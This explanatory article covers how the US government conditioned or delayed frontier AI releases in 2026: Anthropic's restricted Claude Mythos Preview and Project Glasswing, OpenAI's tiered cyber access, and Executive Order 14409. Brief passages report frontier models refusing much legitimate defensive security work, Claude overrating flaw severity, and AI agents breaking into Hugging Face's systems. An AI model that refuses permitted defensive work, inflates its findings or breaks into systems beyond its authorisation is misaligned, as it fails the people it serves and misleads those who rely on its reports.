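# Government conditioning or delay of frontier AI model releases

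## How frontier models are released and where a government can step in

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, treats the term as a "moving relative benchmark". Only a few companies build such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the United States and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. Until recently, an American developer decided more or less alone when to release a model, to whom and on what terms. In 2026 governments began to take part in that decision. Officials asked for early access to models, asked companies to launch to fewer customers than planned, and in June used export-control law to take offline two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. How far a government can go depends a good deal on where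 the model is physically located.

### Weights and access

Training a model produces billions of learned numbers, called its weights. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that a person with the weights and sufficient hardware can run the model independently. That person doesn't need the developer's permission or a connection to its servers.

Most users never hold a model's weights. They have hosted access, which means they type into an app, or their own software sends requests through a programming interface (an API), and the provider's servers send back an answer. A closed model is one whose weights stay with the developer or with hosts the developer has chosen. Those hosts can add their own checks. For instance, Google's cloud platform Vertex AI requires a separate consent step for access to Anthropic's most advanced models, according to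 *Beyond Training* (2026).

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and modify. People often call these models "open source", which is usually inaccurate. Most such releases leave out the training data and training process, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI.

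Release options range from keeping a model inside the company to letting anyone download it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) traces this release gradient to Irene Solaiman, who placed gradual release, hosted access and downloadable weights along one line and argued that each point involves a tradeoff between control and openness. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, divides that line at a single point, where the weights become public. Until the weights are public, the developer can still change filters, revoke access, monitor use or shut the model down.

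### A closed model, from training to withdrawal

The people training a model are the first who can stop it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the phase in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, and a longer hold on the company's largest planned run. It also describes a standing rule for smaller stops. If automated monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are to pause the activity.

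Employees then use the model internally, often on the company's own code and research, before any customer sees it. A developer can set a release gate at this stage, which is a condition the model must meet before anyone releases it or widens access to it. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI required an alignment evaluation, which tests whether the model behaves as its developer intends, and a failure would block internal use. Tests at this stage do not catch everything. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused access to a model built for long tasks after limited internal use exposed new kinds of failure that existing evaluations had missed.

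Before a company releases a model, a government has little control over it and may not know it exists. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that legal duties apply mainly when a company releases a system externally, and that governments generally cannot see what happens before then. Release is an awkward point for legal duties to begin, because a model with dangerous abilities has them from the day training ends.

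Outside testing is the first point at which officials regularly examine a model. In the United States the tester is usually the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests models by agreement with their developers. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can measure capabilities the safeguards might hide. But a bad result does not by itself delay a release. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) observes that at most laboratories an outsider "can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything".

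If the company goes ahead, it may use a staged release, giving the model to a small group of trusted partner organisations before wider groups and the public. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), for example, describes a plan to give a model's advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers, then to more defenders through an access programme. The company decides separately on each expansion, so it can stop before any of them, or a government can ask it to.

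A developer keeps control of a closed model after releasing it to the public, because requests still pass through the developer's servers. Safeguard classifiers (separate models that screen requests or answers) can block prohibited requests there. If someone finds a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, the developer can patch the classifiers for every user at once. It can also apply stricter rules to accounts that look risky, as OpenAI does.

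The last stage is withdrawal, which is fast for a closed model. When Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter in June 2026, it took both models down for everyone within hours, as Rozenshtein recounts. Nobody outside the company could keep running the models, and users kept only the answers they already had. A competitor who has collected enough of those answers can still train another model on them to copy some of the original's abilities (distillation).

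### An open-weight model on the same path

An open-weight model can be released in the same stages as a closed one until its weights are published. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI took this approach with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. It first let vetted security partners examine the model in controlled settings, then broadened access and offered an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. While the model ran only on servers that Z.AI controlled, the company could halt the release at any stage, as the developer of a closed model could.

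An open release differs from a closed one once the company posts the weights for download. Tse and colleagues call open release one-directional because a company can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. The company can no longer admit users in stages, because hobbyists and well-funded hacking teams can download the same file on the same day. It also cannot withdraw the model in the sense described above, since deleting the official copy does not affect the copies that other people have made.

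So safeguards have to come before the weights are published. A developer can filter hazardous material out of the training data, on the reasoning that nobody can reactivate a capability the model never learned. It also has to test the most dangerous version a skilled team could make from the weights, not just the version it plans to publish. After release, control rests mainly with the platforms that distribute model files, such as Hugging Face and ModelScope, and the businesses that run copies for customers. This control is weaker, and the conditions on an original model often get lost when someone uploads a modified one.

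A government that wants a say over an open-weight model must therefore act before the model is published. The American pre-release framework exempted open-weight models when officials previewed it to industry in August 2026, although Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that the administration was considering extending it to them.

### The tools, from request to order

Governments have used or written into law six main tools for intervening in a release, listed here from least to most legal force.

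1. An informal request. Officials ask a company to hold a model back or to show it to fewer people, and the company may lawfully refuse.
2. A voluntary testing agreement. The developer promises a government body early access to its models; Anthropic and OpenAI first made such agreements in 2024, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).
3. Pressure through procurement. A government can make good terms with a supplier depend on its conduct, or stop buying from it, as the Pentagon did when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute that Tom's Hardware traces to limits on autonomous weapons and not to any release.
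4. A licence requirement. The company needs permission for a particular kind of transaction, and the US Commerce Department can impose this on a single firm overnight through an "is informed" letter, which tells the firm that it now needs a licence for a given export. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country.
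5. A filing or approval before launch. A general rule obliges every provider in its scope to register a model or service, or to obtain consent, before the public can use it; China takes this approach to public generative AI services.
6. An order to restrict or withdraw. An authority with a statutory power directs the provider to limit access to a model or take it off the market, a power that the European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission over general-purpose models.

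President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on 2 June 2026, applies at the second step. It sets out a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a "covered frontier model", one that passes a threshold of cyber capability, for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* concludes that developers keep control over the timing of public release, but predicts that parts of the scheme will move into procurement standards and contracts.

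However, a government request can carry more weight in practice than it does in law. A company that has just seen a rival lose two products to an export-control letter will take the next request more seriously than it would have a month earlier. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues on these grounds that the government's steps together amount to a licensing regime, even though no single step created one. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches much the same view from the political right. The administration rejects the description. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relays CNBC's report that developers' lists of trusted partners will need explicit government approval, along with a White House official's reply that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take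 part voluntarily. Outsiders could not check the terms in mid-October because the framework was still unpublished, as Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions*. The order's text supports the official's account, but it does not by itself settle what happens to a company that declines.

### Conditioning, delaying and blocking

A government can condition, delay or block a model's release, though news reports tend to use "restricted", "held up" and "blocked" interchangeably. Suppose a company plans to open a model to everyone on 1 March. A government conditions the release if it accepts the date but attaches terms, such as requiring the company to refuse certain hacking requests or limit one function to vetted customers. It delays the release if the same model comes out on the same terms on 1 April. It blocks the release if the model stays unavailable with no release date. The company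 can meet a condition by its own action and can wait out a delay, but a block ends only when the authority changes its mind.

The same measure can condition, delay or block a release, and its effect can differ from one group to another. When a government asks for a limited preview, it conditions the release for the partners who get the model on launch day and delays it for everybody else. A review period can delay the public release by more than the length of the review. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that the American 30-day window comes before the partner phase, so the wait for the open market can be longer than 30 days. A licence requirement looks like a condition, but it becomes a block if the licence is never granted or if the company cannot restrict only the users the rule covers. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users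 by nationality, so a ban on access by foreigners shut out Americans as well.

The length of a delay also matters, because a hold of several months could begin to resemble a block. Zhang cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open-weight models trail the closed frontier by six months to a year, so such a hold could use up much of the lead that made the model worth releasing or worrying about.

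### Why cyber capability became the trigger

Several developers released models to the public with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices with weapon development, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In 2026 the concern shifted to hacking, as models arrived that could find and exploit software flaws at unusual speed. The first was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted to selected organisations in April, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, these two models reshaped the administration's approach. The June order makes advanced cyber capability the sole measure of a covered frontier model, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. A release gate suits hacking skill better than most other dangers because the order in which people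 get the model matters. A defender can repair a flaw the model finds, but an attacker can exploit it, so a few weeks of early access gives banks, hospitals and software makers time to make repairs. They have much to do in that time because, as Zhang notes, an attacker needs one successful exploit while a defender must guard against all of them. Testers can also observe hacking ability directly, since an exploit either runs or fails. When OpenAI tried Astra on 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, the model found and used two further vulnerabilities that nobody had reported.

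## Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model it had built, and said that it did not plan to offer the model to the public. It instead gave access to about 50 organisations that build or protect widely used software. The launch statement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), says the company restricted access because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and because other developers would soon have similar models. No government had ordered the restriction. Within weeks, the White House was objecting to the number of organisations with access, and OpenAI had mocked the arrangement and then set up a looser one of its own.

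### What the model could do

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could misuse, and an exploit is a working attack that uses one. Anthropic's earlier models were good at finding vulnerabilities but rarely managed to write exploits. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared two models on flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser that Mozilla had since repaired. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, turned the flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

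A second test covered roughly 1,000 open-source projects. The researchers graded the worst crash each model could cause on a scale from 1, a basic crash, to 5, complete control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6's highest result was a single level 3 crash. Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten fully patched programs.

The team then had the model look for previously unknown flaws. They put a program and its source code on an isolated system, asked the model in a short paragraph to find a vulnerability, and left it to read the code, run the program and test its guesses. Many copies worked in parallel on different files, and a final copy filtered out trivial reports. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that lets an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. The thousand runs that found it cost under $20,000. The model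 also combined flaws in Linux to give an ordinary user full control of a computer, in under a day and for less than $2,000. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked for an exploit in the evening and had one by morning.

The model had limits. For example, it found a flaw in software that keeps cloud customers' programs apart but could not produce a working exploit for it. Outsiders also could not verify much of Anthropic's report, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and Anthropic would not describe them. The company published cryptographic fingerprints of some of its reports on these flaws so that readers could later confirm it had held them in April. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, provided some independent evidence. It found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step cyberattacks.

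Anthropic held the model back more because it could write exploits than because it could find flaws. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say they were most worried by the model's ability to combine separate flaws into a complete attack. Safeguards could not easily solve this problem, because a defender checking a repair and a criminal planning a break-in may ask for the same exploit, and a filter strict enough to stop the criminal also blocks the defender. Anthropic wrote in May that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a public release.

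### How Project Glasswing worked

Anthropic named eleven launch partners. Most were large technology companies: Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Apple, the chip designers NVIDIA and Broadcom, and the network supplier Cisco. The others were two security firms, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Partners could use the model to search their own systems and open-source code for weaknesses, and to stage test attacks on their own systems. They could access it only through Anthropic's API or one of three cloud platforms.

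Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) sent to the model and $125 per million tokens it produced. The company also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), published on 22 May, reports that the project's partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. Mozilla's figure is more useful than Cloudflare's because it counts repairs.

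### The White House objection

Before Mythos Preview launched, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned AI executives about model security, according to Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that by mid-April the White House was discussing using the model inside the federal government, even though the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

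On 29 April the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, which would have brought the total to roughly 120. An administration official confirmed the opposition to Bloomberg's Lowenkron and Anderson, in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that officials feared misuse and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve 120 organisations without slowing the government's own use of the model. The government therefore had an interest as a customer as well as in public safety, since the National Security Agency was already using Mythos.

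Anthropic disputed the second ground. "Compute is not a constraint", a spokesperson said in a statement reported in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). The spokesperson did not deny the objection and said the company was talking to the government about bringing in more parties.

Nobody reported a legal order, but the White House's objection seems to have delayed the expansion by about five weeks. On 22 May Anthropic still counted about 50 partners. On 2 June it announced about 150 more, in over 15 countries, which was twice as many additions as the White House had opposed in April. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) described the expansion as following several weeks of close collaboration with partners, the security industry and the US government. The new members included power, water and healthcare organisations, and each had to meet Anthropic's security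 requirements before getting access. Anthropic did not explain how it had settled the earlier dispute. President Trump signed his executive order on pre-release review also on 2 June. According to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026), the requirement for government approval of partner lists, including Glasswing's, followed in July.

### OpenAI's charge and OpenAI's own restrictions

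Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing". He compared it to building a bomb and then selling shelters for $100 million to chosen customers, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. He also acknowledged that some of the safety concerns were real. The shelter comparison fits the selection of customers better than the price, since Anthropic was giving away $100 million in credits.

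OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, a scheme for security professionals, was older than Glasswing and open to far more people. The company held that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" (quoted in CyberScoop, *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity*). But on 7 May it also restricted its GPT-5.5-Cyber model to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure.

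OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. At the default level, the publicly released GPT-5.5 refuses to write an exploit for a published flaw. With trusted access, the same model writes the exploit so that a defender can check whether a fix works. GPT-5.5-Cyber will also run the exploit against a live system the user is authorized to test. OpenAI still prohibits credential theft and attacks on other people's systems.

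The first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber was hardly more skilled than GPT-5.5, as OpenAI had trained it mainly to refuse less. The full version, released on 22 June, was more capable. It turned 39.5% of the known flaws in one benchmark into working exploits, against about 26% for GPT-5.5, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026). Daybreak, the company's wider cyber-defence programme, lets security firms build GPT-5.5 into their products, so that their customers benefit without direct access to the model. It also pays researchers to help open-source projects fix flaws.

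Anthropic kept the whole model from the public, while OpenAI released its model and restricted only a version that refuses fewer requests. OpenAI's choice is safe only if the public version's safeguards hold, and Anthropic had said that no company's safeguards were good enough for a model as strong as Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 may have been that strong. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, it completed a full simulated attack in two of ten attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in three of ten. These figures come third-hand from The Machine Herald's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.5-Cyber to Vetted Defenders* (2026), an AI-written article, and ten attempts are too few to rank the models. They do suggest that OpenAI had come close to matching Mythos Preview within weeks of Anthropic's announcement.

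### Does a head start give defenders enough time?

Carlini and colleagues expect models like Mythos Preview to favour defenders in the long run, because developers will catch flaws before shipping new code. The transition is dangerous because old software is full of flaws and attackers may be quicker to use the new tools. Anthropic gave defenders the model first, hoping they could start repairs before similar models became widely available, which it expected in 6 to 12 months. The plan works only if defenders repair software faster than similar models spread.

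Companies that own their code have done best. Mozilla could find a flaw, fix it and send the new version to users without waiting for anyone else. Palo Alto Networks put more than five times its usual number of patches into one release.

Patching has gone much more slowly in open-source software. Anthropic itself scanned over 1,000 projects and passed the results to their maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. By 22 May it had reported 530 flaws of high or critical severity, and maintainers had patched 75 of them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report more slowly because they needed time to design repairs. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded 1,596 reported flaws of all severities and 97 patches on 22 May. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) counted 5,087 reported flaws and 629 patches. The patched share doubled from 6% to 12%, but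 the number of reported flaws without a known patch rose from about 1,500 to about 4,500. Anthropic says it probably misses some repairs that maintainers make without announcing them.

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, checked Anthropic's public ledger after nearly five months and found 202 entries marked as fixed, although Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). He also found that Claude had overrated the severity of the flaws. Where both ratings were available, Claude had rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. At curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, the maintainers confirmed only one of five reported vulnerabilities. If many of the unpatched flaws are minor, both the backlog and the original findings are less alarming than they first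 appeared.

Releasing a fix can expose the flaw it repairs, because an attacker can compare the new code with the old and work out what was wrong. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview only a flaw's public identifier and a reference to the code change that fixed it, and the model wrote working exploits without help, a job that used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks. Anyone slow to install an update is therefore in more danger after the fix is released than before. Maintainers can't avoid this by holding back a fix, because Anthropic follows the industry convention of publishing a flaw's details after 90 days.

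Attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, of the 1,061 vulnerabilities that researchers found with AI help in the first half of 2026, which is about the usual rate, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. Joos (2026), in *AI finds plenty of security flaws*, reports that only one of the 14 came from Glasswing, and that the median time from a flaw's disclosure to its first confirmed exploitation fell from 120 days to 80 in a year. Recorded Future (2026), a threat-intelligence company, concludes that attackers mostly used AI to assist familiar methods. The low exploitation rate could mean that defenders' head start is working or that Anthropic exaggerated the threat, and nobody can observe what criminals would have done with Mythos Preview in April.

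### Critics and the organisations left out

Some critics doubt that there was much to withhold. The security technologist Bruce Schneier called the project a "fantastic PR move" in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. flyingpenguin's *Claude Mythos & Project Glasswing Independent Security Assessment* (2026) describes a test of that point in which open-weight models produced eight findings in two minutes for $0.75, two of them matching flaws that Anthropic had showcased. The test is fair criticism of the publicity, but it does not address Anthropic's main reason for caution. Carlini and colleagues had said that public models found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked. The large gap they measured was in writing exploits, which the $0.75 test did not cover. Schneier's other complaint,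 that Anthropic asks for trust while withholding the details, is harder to answer. Publishing details of unpatched flaws would help attackers, but without them outsiders cannot check most of the claims.

The Next Web reported that, despite the restriction, a small group in a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview without permission on the day of the announcement.

Organisations outside the restricted release had to do without Mythos Preview. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. At that time, about 200 organisations had access or were due to get it. The rest could still use public models, and enterprise customers patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7. But the safeguards on public models also hinder legitimate security work. Axios'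 *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across frontier models. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reported that the company's ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol model complied with 1.5% of a set of deliberately high-risk security requests, while the restricted GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with 95%.

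Both companies have since widened access. OpenAI now accepts applications for its two Daybreak tiers from individuals as well as organisations. On 6 October Anthropic opened a three-tier programme that any security team can apply to, and said it would move Glasswing's members into one of the tiers.

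## The US executive order of June 2026 on reviewing models before release

On 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directs federal agencies to arrange early government access to the AI models most capable of hacking. The order broke with his earlier policy. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) notes that he had revoked the Biden administration's AI order and resisted proposals that might hold back American developers. Twelve days before signing, he had refused to sign almost the same text.

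### The draft that Trump dropped in May

The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony on 21 May. It cancelled the event about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already travelling to Washington, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger the American lead over China.

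Frazier and Rozenshtein report that David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, had called the president that morning. Sacks reportedly warned that a voluntary review could become a licensing regime, slow American companies and help China. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, citing Politico, says the conversation took place the previous evening. It also mentions another explanation, that some chief executives could not attend and would have sent deputies. Both explanations may be true, but the president's own words support only the worry about China.

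The industry and the president's supporters were divided. OpenAI and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly backed the order. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives had asked Trump to go further and require testing.

Reports also differed on whether the draft would have forced companies to take part. SiliconANGLE (2026) called participation voluntary, but the version it described called on developers to submit models "at least 90 days" before release, which sounds like a requirement. Trump called the order a "blocker", but Tech Policy Press' *Trump Abandons FDA for AI Proposal* found that the leaked text did not support that description.

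The draft order that Trump dropped was voluntary. Gizmodo printed it in full, and Axios (2026) also published it. Under the draft, developers "would be able to" give the government access to a model for up to 90 days before releasing it to trusted partners. The draft also contained, word for word, the clause against mandatory licensing that appears in the signed order.

Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, calls the two texts nearly identical. The main change was to shorten the review window from 90 days to 30. The signed order also adds the Secretary of Commerce to the officials the lead agencies must consult. A critic quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* considered the shorter window a very small concession after what Trump had said in May, and saw the signing as a defeat for Sacks. The text still contained everything Sacks had reportedly warned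 about, apart from the length of the delay.

### What Section 3 provides

Much of the order concerns the government's own computer systems, and one section tells prosecutors to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. Section 3 covers the review of new models. It put three bodies in charge: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks. They had 60 days to produce a benchmark and a framework. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the deadline at 1 August.

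The benchmark is a classified process that measures a model's advanced cyber capabilities and is used to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, among others. Agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company has no right to learn how close its model came to the threshold. The critic quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* objected that most laboratory staff have no security clearance. The people who build a model may therefore not know what the government is testing it for.

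The benchmark measures only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at finding software flaws would not qualify.

The framework gives developers three options:

- They can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered.
- They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners. Rules on confidentiality, security, insider risk and intellectual property apply to this access.
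- They can work with the government to choose the trusted partners.

BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) interprets the last option as the company and officials choosing partners together. Anthropic chose the partners itself for Project Glasswing, which it launched in April. The order has no rule for cases where the company and officials disagree about a partner. The stated purpose of early access is to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. The order also tells CISA to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

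Section 3 does not specify what happens if the government finds a model dangerous. *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* (Mitchell, 2026) reported the day before the cancelled ceremony that the draft would leave that question for later, and the signed order did the same. Under Section 3 alone, officials cannot refuse a release, demand changes or keep the model for more than 30 days, but they can tell the developer what they found and ask it to wait.

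Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new models. Trump's officials cite this clause when critics accuse them of licensing AI. It protects developers less than it seems to, because it limits only what officials can do under Section 3, and Section 5 expressly preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export-control law, which does not depend on Section 3, against two Anthropic models. Under Section 5, the order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a company that felt coerced would have to base its lawsuit on something else.

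### The calendar of one model

Suppose a developer has a covered model ready on 1 September and wants trusted partners to use it for four weeks before releasing it to the public. If the government takes all the time available, the dates are as follows.

| Step | No review | Signed order (30 days) | Dropped draft (90 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government gets access | none | 1 September | 1 September |
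| Trusted partners get access | 1 September | 1 October | 30 November |
| Public release | 29 September | 29 October | 28 December |

The four weeks are an assumption, since the order sets no length for the partner phase. The review delays this developer by 30 days, because it would have staged its release anyway. It delays a developer that would otherwise have released to everyone on 1 September by 58 days. The government can also finish its review early.

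A company could avoid much of the wait by submitting an unfinished model and completing it during the review. But according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, officials encouraged companies in August to share models as close to public release as possible. Testing a later version is more informative, since an early one may lack abilities that the finished model has, but it leaves the developer with less to do during the review. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release timelines should allow for up to 30 days.

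The shorter window also makes the reviewers' job more manageable. Frazier and Rozenshtein doubted that the government had the resources for 90-day reviews. They cited Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who had pointed to a recent three-month stretch in which companies released six models. If those releases had been evenly spaced, officials would have been reviewing about six models at once with 90-day reviews, but about two with 30-day reviews.

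### How the order differs from the CAISI agreements

Some federal testers had early access to models before the order, through agreements Anthropic and OpenAI made in 2024 with the body now called CAISI. On 5 May 2026 the administration announced further agreements with several leading developers (EY, 2026). Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the May draft extended these agreements and mainly added a way to coordinate.

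The signed order adds a threshold, a maximum review period and a government role in choosing the first outside users. It also moves the lead from a civilian standards body to the Treasury and the security agencies. The order does not name CAISI. The lead agencies consult the Secretary of Commerce through CAISI's parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has no other role.

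Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill for civilian-led oversight, argues that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). The NSA has expertise in hacking that few civilian bodies can match. However, it was already using Mythos in the spring, so the agency that decides which models are covered is also a customer for them.

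### The clearinghouse for software flaws

Early access to a model helps defenders only if somebody repairs the flaws it finds, and Project Glasswing had shown how quickly reports of unpatched flaws pile up. Section 2(d) of the order therefore directed the Treasury to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with the NSA, CISA, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Private participation was voluntary. The clearinghouse was to coordinate searches for vulnerabilities so that organisations did not duplicate work, check that reported flaws were real, and prioritise repairs.

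The order allowed 30 days for this. The White House (2026) announced the result, GOLD EAGLE, on 14 July and said it had begun to receive and rank vulnerabilities. Passenger Transport's *Critical Cybersecurity Updates for Transportation Stakeholders* (2026) describes it as software added to VINCE, an existing platform for reporting and tracking flaws. This could spare maintainers some duplicate reports and show them which flaws to fix first, though they still have to write the patches.

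The clearinghouse depends on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which was due to expire on 30 September 2026. The act protects companies from liability for sharing information about flaws, which makes them more willing to share it. A senior official said that without renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged", according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a court brief by a nonpartisan group. In August the Senate passed a stopgap bill that would extend the law only to 11 December, when it would need renewal again. Frazier and Rozenshtein also wondered why the Treasury should run a cybersecurity programme, and suggested that the reason may be Bessent's large role in AI policy after Mythos.

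### The framework of August 2026

A White House official said on 3 August that the agencies had finished the voluntary framework by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. On 4 August, White House staff went through the framework with a larger group that included Meta and Nvidia. Nolan reports that the companies present agreed to the arrangement.

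Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people briefed on those meetings. According to *Inside Trump's AI framework*, it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. The order had tied coverage to one measurable ability, hacking. If the leaked wording is accurate, officials now have more discretion over which models are covered, unless the classified benchmark still limits them.

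The government would keep a submitted model in a high-security environment during the 30 days, with detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would review it, so no single office would be responsible. Employees would have limited access to the model during that time. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own staff. If she is right, this is the most demanding term in the framework, because a company would lose a month of its own work with its best model as well as a month of sales. The restriction came shortly after OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems, an incident that involved an unreleased model.

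The sources could not say who would qualify as a trusted partner or whether a foreign government could be one. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reports that the European Union declined to comment and that the United Kingdom did not reply.

### Why the framework is secret

The White House never planned to publish the framework. An official told Axios that the administration did not have to share a document with everyone just because it was unclassified. The order does not require publication. But Protect Democracy points out that the order classifies only the benchmarking process, and argues that the framework itself must be unclassified because officials showed it to private companies.

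There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. A developer that knew the test could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a foreign intelligence service could learn which abilities the NSA fears most. The harm in publishing the rules for choosing partners or logging access is less clear, and the official did not name any.

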